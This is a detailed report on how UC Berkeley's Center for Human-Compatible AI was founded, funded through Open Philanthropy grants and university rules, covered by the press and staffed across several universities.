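# How Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI was founded, organised and funded

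## What CHAI is and how money reaches a university research centre

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is an AI safety research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Its director is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor of computer science and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most widely used AI textbooks. CHAI opened in August 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 to the university, recommended by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The investigators who joined Russell came from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan.

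The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) aims, according to its *About* page, to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". AI researchers ordinarily give a machine an objective and judge the machine by how well it achieves it. A slightly wrong objective does little harm if the machine is weak, but a machine more capable than its makers might achieve it in a way nobody predicted, and the damage might be permanent. CHAI wants researchers to work on machines they can prove will behave well towards people, instead of treating the ability to achieve arbitrary objectives as the goal. Since what counts as "beneficial" depends on what people are like, the work includes social science as well as computer science. An early topic was inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for working out what somebody values from a record of what they do.

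CHAI has its own director, website and newsletter, but it is part of the university, not a separate legal body. The clearest public evidence is the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Privacy Policy*, last updated in October 2018. It names the Regents of the University of California, the board that governs the whole university system, as the "data controller" (the body responsible under European law for the personal information CHAI collects). The policy would prove little on its own, but the donation link on CHAI's website also leads to a UC Berkeley site, and Open Philanthropy listed its grants for CHAI as grants to UC Berkeley. When Russell wins a grant, the university receives the money, signs the agreement, holds the bank account and employs the staff.

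### Who pays when Open Philanthropy "recommends" a grant

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), so it was still a joint project of the two organisations when CHAI won its first grant. Tuna later explained, in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz built a separate organisation instead of hiring their own foundation staff because they wanted other donors to use its research too.

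Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. By then, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) attributes the change to the organisation's growing work with many donors. CHAI's two large grants, in 2016 and 2021, came before the name change.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, most of its staff work for two entities that make no grants. They investigate a proposal and then recommend it to another body that holds money, which may be the Good Ventures Foundation, a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity, which pays out on the donor's advice) or one of several affiliated organisations. Grantees evidently find this confusing, since the first question in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* is why a grant comes from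 an entity with a different name.

The extra step seldom changes the outcome. By Coefficient Giving's own count, over 99% of the grants it has recommended have gone through. Tuna chairs the board of the company whose staff recommend the grants, and Moskovitz sits on it. Before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy described the two as its main funders, who provided most of its grant money and covered its running costs.

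Open Philanthropy wrote that it "recommended" the founding grant, while the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) and Good Ventures both wrote that Open Philanthropy "awarded" it. None of the three public notices identifies the entity that sent the money. Tuna and Moskovitz are the likely source because Good Ventures listed the grant on its website, but the listing does not show whether their foundation paid Berkeley directly or through a donor-advised fund.

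### Gift or sponsored award

Before Berkeley can use a donor's money, its staff must classify it as a gift or a sponsored award. The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) defines a gift as a voluntary contribution with a charitable motive that brings the donor no substantial benefit and leaves the donor no control. It defines a sponsored award as an exchange in which the university promises a defined product or a set of activities in return for support.

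Money from the US federal government is always a sponsored award rather than a gift. So is money that comes with a proprietary product for the university to test, or that gives the funder rights in the university's inventions or a say over how it publishes results. Where none of these applies, staff weigh less conclusive signs. A sponsor may set a precise scope of work, ask for a detailed technical report or a line-by-line account of expenses, set an end date, and want unspent money back. A donor gives up most of these controls, but can restrict the gift to a purpose, agree a general budget for it and expect a short narrative and financial report. The gift is normally irrevocable, and the university keeps control of how it uses the funds.

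The funder's name for a payment doesn't affect whether the university books it as a gift. Private foundations almost always call their payments grants, even when the university books them as gifts. It also doesn't matter whether the funder refuses to pay overhead, wants to approve press releases or reserves a right to audit the accounts. The University of California wrote the 2022 policy because its campuses had asked for clearer rules as money from foundations and companies grew. The previous policy dated from 1980 and was still in force when CHAI received both of its large grants.

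No public document shows whether Berkeley booked CHAI's grants as gifts or as sponsored awards, and the evidence is mixed. Each large grant ran for a stated number of years, which is one sign of a sponsored award. Another is that, under the terms Coefficient Giving now publishes, most awards have a termination date, and the university must return any money it has not spent or contracted to spend by then unless the funder agrees to an extension. Other evidence suggests gifts. Open Philanthropy's 2016 notice specified no deliverable and listed only topics that the centre "may focus on", and Coefficient Giving tells grantees that it mostly follows their progress through phone calls and direct questions from its programme officers. It would help a director with similar terms to ask the campus how it classifies the grant before drawing up a budget, because the classification determines what the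 university charges.

### What the university keeps

Berkeley charges indirect costs on sponsored awards to pay for buildings, administration and other expenses that are hard to assign to a single project. The current rates are 60.5% for research and 40% for other sponsored activities. *Contracts & Grants*, a page for grant writers at Berkeley's Lawrence Hall of Science, lists both rates, and the latest Berkeley entry in the University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025) gives the same research rate. The campuses negotiate these rates with the US Department of Health and Human Services, but the University of California also applies them to private sponsors.

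Berkeley adds its 60.5% rate to only some of a project's direct costs, such as salaries and travel, so it keeps less than 60.5 cents of every grant dollar. UC Davis' *Understanding Indirect (Facilities and Administration) Costs and Addressing Common Myths* puts the usual share of a whole grant at roughly 25 to 33%.

CHAI's main funder, Coefficient Giving, pays far less than that. Its *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits a university to 10% of direct costs, and the organisation tells grantees that the limit is non-negotiable. The main grantee also cannot charge indirect costs on money it passes to another institution, which matters to CHAI because its investigators work at several universities. The policy set the same limit when the organisation was called Open Philanthropy, though it is unclear whether the limit already applied in 2016. Berkeley can accept the lower rate because the University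 of California lets its campus chancellors approve exceptions.

Gifts to UC Berkeley carry a fee instead of indirect costs. The university's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006, last revised in 2021) sets the fee at 5.0% for most gifts and 10.5% for research gifts. A research gift is irrevocable, supports the research of particular faculty members or programmes, and requires no deliverables. Of the 10.5%, 7.5 percentage points go to the unit that administers the gift, 2.0 to central research offices, and 1.0 to a fund for future research. Berkeley takes the fee once, when it transfers the gift to the unit.

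The table below applies the published rates to a hypothetical $1 million grant. The first row assumes that every direct cost is subject to the charge, so it overstates what Berkeley would take.

| How Berkeley treats the money | Charge | University keeps | Left for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored research at the full rate | 60.5% added to direct costs | $376,900 | $623,100 |
| Sponsored research under the funder's limit | 10% added to direct costs | $90,900 | $909,100 |
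| Research gift | 10.5% of the gift | $105,000 | $895,000 |
| Other gift | 5.0% of the gift | $50,000 | $950,000 |

In the third row, a 10.5% fee on the whole gift comes to about 11.7% of what remains, which exceeds the funder's limit if the funder counts a gift fee as overhead. Coefficient Giving defines indirect costs as general operating and administrative expenses that do not belong to a specific project, which seems broad enough to include a gift fee. If a donor refuses to pay Berkeley's ordinary 5.0% fee, a dean or vice chancellor may forgo half of it and cover the other half, but the campus sets out no such exception for research gifts. If CHAI's grants were gifts, someone would have to reconcile the two rules at today's rates. No public document shows how Berkeley and the funder dealt with this.

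The University of California forbids its employees from presenting a sponsored award as a gift to avoid indirect costs, or a gift as a sponsored award to avoid the fee on gifts.

UC Davis argues that a low overhead rate is not purely a gain for research, because it leaves less money for the facilities and administration that research still needs. The university has an interest in that argument, but those facilities do have to be paid for. A centre that brings in 10% overhead probably relies on support paid for by other funds.

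### From the university's account to the researcher

The paperwork for a research gift at Berkeley starts with the *Research Gift Intake Form* from University Development and Alumni Relations. Research administrators use it to request a gift agreement, to send an agreement for review and signature by someone authorised to sign for the university, and to deposit a cheque or wire transfer in a new or existing fund. The centre can draw on the money only after it has been deposited.

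From that point the centre is spending university money under university rules. CHAI warned job applicants in its privacy policy that some posts involve Berkeley's own recruitment process as well as CHAI's, and that the university's personnel staff might see their applications. Berkeley is also the legal buyer for the centre's purchases, so a contract for event staff or computing time has to satisfy the university's purchasing and accounting rules. Some CHAI jobs are not on the Berkeley payroll and run through outside organisations, chiefly the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that hires staff and buys services for university researchers.

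Under the current terms of Coefficient Giving, the funder, a grantee who wants to change the budget or significantly change the planned activities asks a programme officer, and some changes need a formal amendment to the grant. The grant does not cover expenses from before its official start date, so a centre that starts hiring before that date has to pay those early costs from other funds.

### A commitment is not a year's budget

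Delays of this kind are one reason to distinguish a commitment, the amount a funder announces for a whole grant period, from spending, the amount the centre uses in a given year. Press notices conflate the two. Suppose a funder announces $5 million over five years. The centre spends $300,000 in the first year, while it is still hiring, and then $800,000, $1.2 million, $1.3 million and $1.4 million. The announced amount is more than sixteen times the first year's spending, and the average of $1 million a year does not match spending in any of the five years.

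Some pledges to a university can also be revoked. The University of California notes that donors who plan to pay through a donor-advised fund or a family foundation may make a written pledge that is non-binding and revocable, because of the legal rules on such funds. The gift becomes irrevocable only when the university receives the money. The amount of a grant can change after it is announced. Open Philanthropy updated the figure for CHAI's 2021 renewal in April 2024, and it now stands at $11,955,246 over five years.

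CHAI's founding grant averages about $1.1 million a year over five years. Russell estimated at the time that the centre, with full funding, could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year. Neither figure is CHAI's actual spending.

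## Winning the first grant in 2016

Stuart Russell had been in touch with Open Philanthropy, CHAI's future funder, for at least two and a half years before the centre opened. Open Philanthropy's staff interviewed him on February 28, 2014, and spoke to two other senior computer scientists around the same time, according to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its early review of the cause. They wanted to find out why mainstream researchers had responded so little to arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. They paused the investigation when they heard that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, was organising a conference on the subject. They attended it, and Open Philanthropy then helped to pay for FLI's 2015 competition for research grants. FLI also became one of Russell's funders.

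The fullest public account of the decision is Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016). Open Philanthropy wrote that it had discussed a grant with Russell "several times", and that they began to discuss a new centre "in more concrete terms" only after it had made AI risk a major priority for 2016. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, announced that priority on May 6 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). CHAI opened less than four months later.

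Karnofsky had not expected to spend so much so soon. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (a longer essay with the same main title as the early review), he wrote that he saw few "shovel-ready" grants, which his staff could investigate and recommend quickly. He warned that Open Philanthropy might not recommend large sums for a long time, and said that the year's bet was mainly of senior staff time. Academic centres were on his list of things to fund eventually. Russell probably got funding early because he already had a senior post, a university to hold the money, colleagues willing to join him and a funder who knew his work.

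Open Philanthropy described its process in two sentences, which mention no open competition, written proposal or outside review of the centre. Its staff had consulted AI researchers that spring, but about the cause in general. They requested 35 conversations and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, but a few prominent researchers whom he suspected of scepticism declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards sympathetic researchers. Berkeley staff reviewed the grant notice before publication, so it is a poor source for doubts about the grantee.

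### Three reasons for an academic centre

Karnofsky complained that few people working on AI risk had much experience of mainstream AI research, while mainstream researchers had little incentive to take up the subject. The specialist groups were also small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to Open Philanthropy, so CHAI's founding grant alone would give it slightly more than either per year, on average. Open Philanthropy expected an academic centre to help in three ways.

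Open Philanthropy thought that a centre would make it much easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety, and that some of them would then make a career of it. This assumes that there were interested people held back mainly by having nowhere to go. Karnofsky had some evidence of this, since many strong academics had applied to FLI's competition. But those applicants had found the subject without a centre, and some of CHAI's future students might have done so too. A centre adds to the field only those people who would otherwise have worked on something else, and nobody can count them directly. The plan could also have failed for lack of jobs, because a student who writes a thesis on AI safety needs a post afterwards, and one centre with five years of money could offer very few.

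Open Philanthropy also hoped that researchers already committed to the subject would give it more time and produce better work. A grant can pay for students, postdoctoral researchers and sometimes relief from teaching, but a professor's other projects still take time, and the money doesn't guarantee the right kind of help. Open Philanthropy later judged that the founding grant had not covered everything the research needed. Conversations with professors and students had persuaded it that CHAI "could make more progress with more engineering support", so it recommended $250,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for machine learning engineers to work with CHAI.

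Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. Berkeley's name and Russell's textbook probably mattered more here than the amount of money. The danger was that other AI researchers would see the centre as alarmist, or as pushing a donor's agenda on their field. Karnofsky had warned that promoting lines of research without the support of leading researchers could make people take the whole subject less seriously. CHAI's seven co-investigators and collaborators, all university professors, gave it some protection against this.

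### What the history of other fields could show

Open Philanthropy supported its reasoning with an impression, from a study still in progress, that new academic centres had historically been "a very common part" of successful philanthropic efforts to build fields. Luke Muehlhauser announced the study's results in *New Report on Early Field Growth* on April 26, 2017, eight months after the grant.

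The full study supports the claim only loosely. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) concluded that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods of building a young field and that these "often work". Centres are one of the methods he lists, along with workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and calls for proposals. Funders tended to pay for several at once, and he did not try to separate their effects.

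Muehlhauser examined bioethics most thoroughly, and that case resembles CHAI's in several respects. The Rockefeller Foundation gave the Hastings Center much of its early money, and the Kennedy Foundation paid to create the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early recruits wrote the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, two of the most influential texts in the field. Muehlhauser estimated the total cost at $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and he thought the field would have grown much more slowly without that money.

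He also thought the funders "got lucky". American doctors had neglected medical ethics, so when courts and government commissions wanted experts on it in the 1970s and 1980s, they turned to the bioethicists. Karnofsky saw a similar neglect of risk among AI researchers in 2016, but no funder could control whether anybody in power would later seek AI safety experts.

Law and economics, the application of economic analysis to legal rules, spread differently. Henry Manne set up the first law-school centre for it and ran seminars for professors and judges. The John M. Olin Foundation then paid for programmes at leading law schools, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to follow. Eight more acquired Olin-funded programmes or centres between 1986 and 1989. The foundations spent a modest sum, at least $4.45 million over 1985–1989, but much of its effect came from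 rivalry between universities. A single centre at Berkeley could start a similar process without any assurance that Stanford or MIT would join in.

A more basic problem with reasoning from successes is that if funders set up centres in nearly every field they try to build, centres will be just as common in the fields that did not flourish as in those that did. Muehlhauser did look at two fields that grew slowly, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology, but he did not report whether anyone had founded academic centres for them. He suspected, very tentatively, that their advocates had done harm by courting the public before they had much technical work to show, and by disparaging scientists in neighbouring fields. He allowed that the doubtful feasibility of both ideas might fully explain their slow growth.

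He chose his cases partly because they resembled the field of AI risk in mid-2016 and partly because good sources were available, which probably favours fields that grew large enough to attract historians. He looked at all of them quickly except bioethics. This evidence makes a new centre a reasonable thing to try, but a funder can't use it to work out the odds of success.

### The bet on Russell

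Open Philanthropy also made the grant because it thought that supporting Russell's work in general, with or without a centre, was likely to do good. It said he seemed more focused on the potential risks of advanced AI "than any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware", and it saw him as an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field.

The comparison is plausible, but it covers only people the funder knew about, and Russell was well placed to be noticed. He sat on FLI's Science Advisory Board and on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group at Cambridge. Open Philanthropy had ties to the same community. Karnofsky admitted he worried that his organisation was in an "echo chamber", in which its views were reinforced by its closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community (people who try to do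 the most good with their money and careers). It might have overlooked a professor with equally good ideas but fewer connections.

Muehlhauser's account of law and economics offers some support for backing individuals, since he credits much of the field's early success to Manne's persistence as an organiser and fundraiser. The political scientist Steven Teles, on whose history Muehlhauser relied, found that successful conservative donors trusted their own judgement of such people over numerical targets, though they also spread their funding. A host university risks losing such a centre, as Manne's moved from Miami to Emory and then to George Mason.

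Open Philanthropy presented its bet on Russell and the case for a centre as more separate than they were. Students would come to Berkeley largely to work with him, and his standing would make the subject more respectable. If he had fallen ill, moved away or lost interest, both arguments for the grant would have failed. Open Philanthropy gave only even odds that within two years CHAI would be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. It was evidently satisfied enough to renew the grant in 2021 with a larger sum, which it said would let CHAI expand its research and student training. The renewal is weak evidence that the first grant succeeded, however, because Open Philanthropy was judging its own choice.

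### The budget

The founding grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, which was 56–74% of the $1.5–2 million that Russell thought he could spend in the first year. He also told Open Philanthropy that the centre's budget could later grow to about $7 million a year, and the grant's average was about 16% of that.

| Source | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding grant | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1,111,110 |
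| Leverhulme Trust | about $1,500,000 | 10 years | about $150,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | about $340,000 | unknown | unknown |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency | about $280,000 | unknown | unknown |

The last three rows are money that Russell already had for his own research and that of his students. The Leverhulme Trust is a British research charity, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military. The three grants total about $2.1 million, but the Leverhulme money covers ten years. Adding a tenth of it each year would have brought CHAI's average income to about $1.26 million a year, still short of the lower estimate. If Russell had also spent all of the FLI and DARPA money in the first year, that year's total would have been about $1.88 million. He could have done that only once, and Open Philanthropy understood that he had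 already committed most of these funds or would do so soon.

A shortfall against the estimate was not necessarily a problem in the first year, while CHAI was still hiring. A grantee may be able to spend more than the average early on, but the grant would then run out sooner. It would last about three years and eight months at $1.5 million a year, and less than ten months at $7 million a year. If the funder's present 10% limit on indirect costs applied in 2016 and overhead reached that limit, $5,050,500 was left for the work itself, or about $1.01 million a year.

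The grant was large enough to determine whether CHAI would open. Open Philanthropy believed that Russell would not announce such a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of nobody else who would consider providing that soon. The most obvious alternative was Elon Musk, who had paid for most of FLI's grant programme. But according to Karnofsky, Musk was by then putting his time and much of his money into OpenAI, then a non-profit research company. Funders have some reason to believe that their own grants are decisive, but nothing in Russell's existing funding suggests that he could have opened the centre without this one.

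### Why the funder did not wait for the government

Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research, for an Expedition, one of the largest awards its computing directorate makes. Open Philanthropy described the possible award as roughly $7–10 million over ten years. Under the NSF's *Expeditions in Computing*, a winner could receive up to $2 million a year for five years, so the ten years is probably a mistake. Over five years, the award would come to $1.4–2 million a year, enough to cover nearly all of Russell's first-year budget estimate without any help from Open Philanthropy, compared with about half if it were spread over ten.

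The NSF required a preliminary proposal by May 2, 2016, so Russell had presumably applied before Karnofsky announced his new priority four days later. Full proposals were due on January 18, 2017. The NSF told applicants to plan for a start about 19 months after the preliminary deadline, in December 2017, and expected to make two to four awards in total. Open Philanthropy knew that the odds were poor and expected no decision until at least a few months after January 2017, and it set the size of its grant without waiting for one.

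Later events supported that choice. Helen Wright (2018), in *NSF invests $30 million to pursue transformative advances at frontiers of computing*, reported the three winning projects on March 1, 2018, eighteen months after CHAI opened. Ion Stoica of Berkeley led one on secure real-time decisions by AI systems, Frederic Chong of Chicago led one on quantum computing, and Ashutosh Sabharwal of Rice led one on medical imaging. Russell led none of them, so apparently his bid failed or he dropped it before the final round, though no public statement confirms either. He is unlikely to have shared in Stoica's award, because the NSF allowed each person to take part in only one proposal and he had led his own.

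Open Philanthropy would have lost little even if Russell had won the $10 million NSF Expedition award. Together with the founding grant, the award would have given CHAI about $3.1 million a year, less than half of what he eventually hoped to spend. A more cautious approach would have been to make a small grant in 2016 and a larger one after the NSF had decided.

A small first grant would have made recruitment harder. Russell wanted to hire and train people. Ariel Conn's *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), published two days after the launch, quoted his statement to FLI: "We hope to find some excellent PhD students and postdocs". A doctorate in computer science at an American university commonly takes five years or more, so an applicant choosing between supervisors has good reason to ask how long the money will last. Russell could not have given a confident answer while he waited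 for the NSF. Open Philanthropy thought long-term support would make it easier for him to recruit, and Karnofsky regarded steady support for young fields as one of the things philanthropy does best.

Five years is only just long enough to assure doctoral students of funding. A student who arrived in the autumn of 2016 could expect support for most of a doctorate, but one who arrived in 2018 would have had about three years before the founding grant ended, and would then have depended on teaching work, another award or a renewal.

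### The launch and the press

CHAI announced its opening on August 29, 2016. CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is a notice from that day for an article by Jeffrey Norris in *Berkeley News*, the university's news service. Coverage elsewhere followed within days, some of it about the technical problem Russell wanted to solve and some about catastrophe.

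Amina Khan (2016) gave the calmest account, in *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* for the *Los Angeles Times*. The article covered CHAI alongside a new centre at the University of Southern California that planned to apply existing AI to problems such as homelessness and the spread of HIV. Russell explained his subject through King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and starved because his food did too. He added that a machine could not be certain of people's values even if it learned them by watching their behaviour, since people do not always act on their values. Khan mentioned the fear that AI might overthrow humanity but reported that experts saw no near prospect of it.

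Joe Carmichael interviewed Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist and one of CHAI's co-investigators, for the online magazine *Inverse*. He asked Selman whether the centre's name implied that AI and people were incompatible, and what the likeliest doomsday would be. Selman said the most concrete risk he saw was an arms race in autonomous weapons. He also stressed that many researchers considered the danger manageable, and he talked about simultaneous translation and household robots for the elderly. *Inverse* headlined the interview *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, although none of the research topics that Open Philanthropy had listed for CHAI concerned weapons.

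On August 30, *The Guardian* published an article by Olivia Solon, which CHAI listed on its site. The headline, as given in CHAI's *The Rise of Robots* (2016), included the phrase "Forget Evil AI" and called the real risk "Far More Insidious". In the philanthropy press, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* presented Open Philanthropy as the latest of several technology donors to take up the cause.

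Karnofsky had feared that exaggerated reports of AI risk could bring on premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the whole discussion. Muehlhauser later suspected that early popular attention had hurt cryonics and nanotechnology in a similar way. CHAI was less vulnerable than those fields because its investigators belonged to the discipline they hoped to change and had published in it for years. Selman and Russell also spent much of their interviews explaining how AI could turn out well. There is no sign that the coverage did CHAI lasting harm, though such harm would be hard to measure.

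The reports were less reliable on money. Conn listed FLI and DARPA as "other funders" of the centre. TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016), a blog post from a research project that included the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel, described the Leverhulme and FLI grants as additional money for the centre's research. Open Philanthropy had counted all of these as earlier support for Russell and his students, most of it already committed. Carmichael and Conn both reported the size of the founding grant but not that it had to last five years.

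## Joining investigators at several universities

Seven professors joined Russell when CHAI opened: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths from Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern from Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja from Michigan. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant notice listed them as "co-Principal Investigators and collaborators" without specifying who had which role, but TerraSwarm called all seven co-principal investigators two days after the launch. A principal investigator at an American university leads a funded project and is responsible for how its money is used.

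### What the seven brought

Open Philanthropy named four topics that CHAI might study and did not assign them to anyone. Most of them fit the professors' fields well.

One topic was inverse reinforcement learning from several kinds of evidence, such as text and video. Abbeel had worked on apprenticeship learning, a closely related method in which a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. His algorithms flew helicopters through manoeuvres that only exceptional human pilots can perform, according to CHAI's *Our People*. Baveja specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Dragan studied robots that work alongside people and must account for how people react to them.

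CHAI also planned to study objectives that contain terms such as "health" and "death", which are only partly defined and only partly observable by a machine. Steele (2016) reports in *Teaching human values to artificial intelligences* that Selman and Halpern both worked on decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Selman had recently worked on self-driving cars, which must judge whether overtaking a slow vehicle is worth the risk.

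Halpern's later paper *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) considers a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will hit one person and stop. If the model treats the collision and the death as separate events, whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death, because the five would live even if the one survived. If the model contains only the death, whoever diverts the trolley intends it. A machine with a rule against intentional killing could therefore act differently depending on how its designers had described the same situation.

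The work of Griffiths, a psychologist, fit a third topic, the structure of human values and the effect of people's limited reasoning and inconsistency. He compared the way people solve problems with the best possible solution. A machine that assumes people never make mistakes will treat each mistake as a preference, so it needs a model of how people go wrong. Jaime Fernández Fisac, a doctoral student, worked on this with Griffiths, Dragan and two other students. Earlier models of a person teaching a robot had assumed that both were perfectly rational and could coordinate in advance. In the new model, the person tries to act instructively, and the robot takes into account that the person can make mistakes. CHAI reports that this seemed to produce more competent robots. The project is a good example of what a centre can gain by combining fields, but both professors had joined from Berkeley,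 so it is not evidence that collaboration between campuses worked.

The investigators' expertise was least suited to the conceptual questions, which covered ideal value systems, trade-offs between people and whether values stay stable over time. Wellman's research on markets and game theory dealt with parties who want different things. But none of the seven held a post in philosophy or economics, and Steele reported that the team expected to add experts in both fields and in social science soon.

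### Students, subawards and meetings

Professors in a centre that spans several universities each stay on their own university's payroll. That university also admits their doctoral students and employs them as research assistants. If Berkeley holds the grant and wants to pay for a student at Cornell, it normally makes a subaward, a contract under which Cornell does part of the work and Berkeley reimburses it. The two universities agree on the tasks, budget and dates. Cornell then hires the student under its own rules and bills Berkeley, which checks the bills and remains responsible to the funder for the whole grant.

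More simply, a funder can make a separate grant to each university, or the centre can pay only for distant professors to travel to meetings, which needs no subaward.

It is not clear which of these CHAI used. Open Philanthropy announced a single sum for Berkeley and gave no split between campuses. An equal split of the founding grant seems unlikely, because it would have given each of the eight professors about $139,000 a year before overhead and left nothing for central staff. Formal subawards may not have been the main route, since Russell (2023) writes in *Progress Report* that CHAI "is supported by gifts from independent donors", and universities normally make subawards under sponsored awards rather than gifts. But he may have been using "gifts" loosely.

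Published papers don't show which funder paid for whose time, because researchers often thank several funders at once. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for example, acknowledges both the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy.

In September 2026 CHAI's website listed 21 graduate students, overwhelmingly at Berkeley. Twelve of their entries named Russell, CHAI's director, as an adviser, and none named an adviser at Cornell, Michigan or Princeton. Some entries are years out of date, and professors at those three universities may have students who work on CHAI's topics but don't appear on its website.

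Internships can also start a collaboration between two universities without a contract between them. Oliver Richardson, one of Halpern's doctoral students at Cornell, worked as a CHAI intern with Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at Berkeley, on interpreting reward functions, the formulas that score a machine's behaviour.

CHAI has also held a workshop roughly every year since 2017. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the first to May 5–6 of that year. More than 200 people attended the seventh, in June 2023, at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. It covered eight subjects, each beginning with a tutorial for everyone and continuing with more detailed sessions in at most two parallel tracks. This format suits a mixed group, since a psychologist and a roboticist would struggle to criticise each other's work without first learning the basics. In October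 2022, CHAI used government money to hold a smaller meeting, where 51 people spent a weekend on a research agenda for provably safe AI.

Between meetings, members could keep up with new research by email. Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary, became public in April 2018, after a similar series of emails had circulated inside CHAI. Workshops and newsletters cost far less than funding a student at each campus, but they mostly help people exchange ideas rather than carry out the research.

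### Changes in the roster

The table compares the seven with the faculty whom CHAI listed in September 2026, leaving out Russell.

| Professor | Main field | University in 2016 notice | Listing in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieter Abbeel | Robot learning | Berkeley | Berkeley |
| Anca Dragan | Human-robot interaction | Berkeley | Berkeley |
| Tom Griffiths | Cognitive science | Berkeley | Princeton |
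| Bart Selman | Reasoning and planning | Cornell | Cornell |
| Joseph Halpern | Decision theory | Cornell | Not listed |
| Michael Wellman | Markets and game theory | Michigan | Michigan |
| Satinder Singh Baveja | Reinforcement learning | Michigan | Michigan |
| Tania Lombrozo | Psychology of reasoning | Not listed | Berkeley (out of date) |
| Emma Pierson | Inequality and healthcare | Not listed | Berkeley |
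| Serina Chang | Public health and social science | Not listed | Berkeley |

Griffiths stayed on the list when he moved to Princeton, so CHAI gained a contact at another university instead of losing him, as a conventional laboratory usually would. Lombrozo's entry still lists her at Berkeley, with a note that she "will be joining" Princeton in July 2018, so she had probably joined CHAI before then. She studies how people learn, reason and make decisions, using psychology experiments and ideas from philosophy.

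Halpern is the only one of the seven no longer listed as faculty, and he is not listed as an affiliate either. CHAI gives no date or reason. Pierson and Chang joined later, and their work on health and inequality extends CHAI's interests well beyond the 2016 topics. Both are at Berkeley, so with Halpern gone, CHAI's presence at Cornell and Michigan has not grown.

The titles have also become less precise. Dragan's biography in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) still lists her as a co-principal investigator. CHAI now lists all ten professors under "Faculty", which doesn't show who is responsible for any of its money.

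Most of the economists, philosophers and social scientists the founders had hoped for came as affiliates, researchers associated with CHAI who are not its investigators. They include the philosophers Lara Buchak and Niko Kolodny, the economist Demian Pouzo, the sociologist Marion Fourcade, and Gillian Hadfield, who trained in both law and economics. Affiliates need not do much work for CHAI. Vincent Corruble of Sorbonne Université spent the summer of 2019 there, but many entries in the list of affiliates describe only careers elsewhere. The list also includes former members of CHAI, such as Rosie Campbell, so it is partly a record of past connections.

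### The central staff

Mark Nitzberg is CHAI's executive director. He has a doctorate in computer vision but spent much of his career building companies, including one, bought by Amazon, that made assistive technology for people with low vision. He also leads strategic outreach for the Berkeley AI Research Lab, which includes CHAI.

Rosie Campbell became assistant director in October 2017, according to Timelines, over a year after the launch. She came from the BBC's research department, where she had been an engineer. Sarah Otis is now assistant director. Caroline Jeanmaire was director of strategic research and partnerships from 2019 to 2021 and also ran external relations. Russell's executive assistant, J.P. Gonzales, handles administration, travel, events and press for him and CHAI, though BERI employs him.

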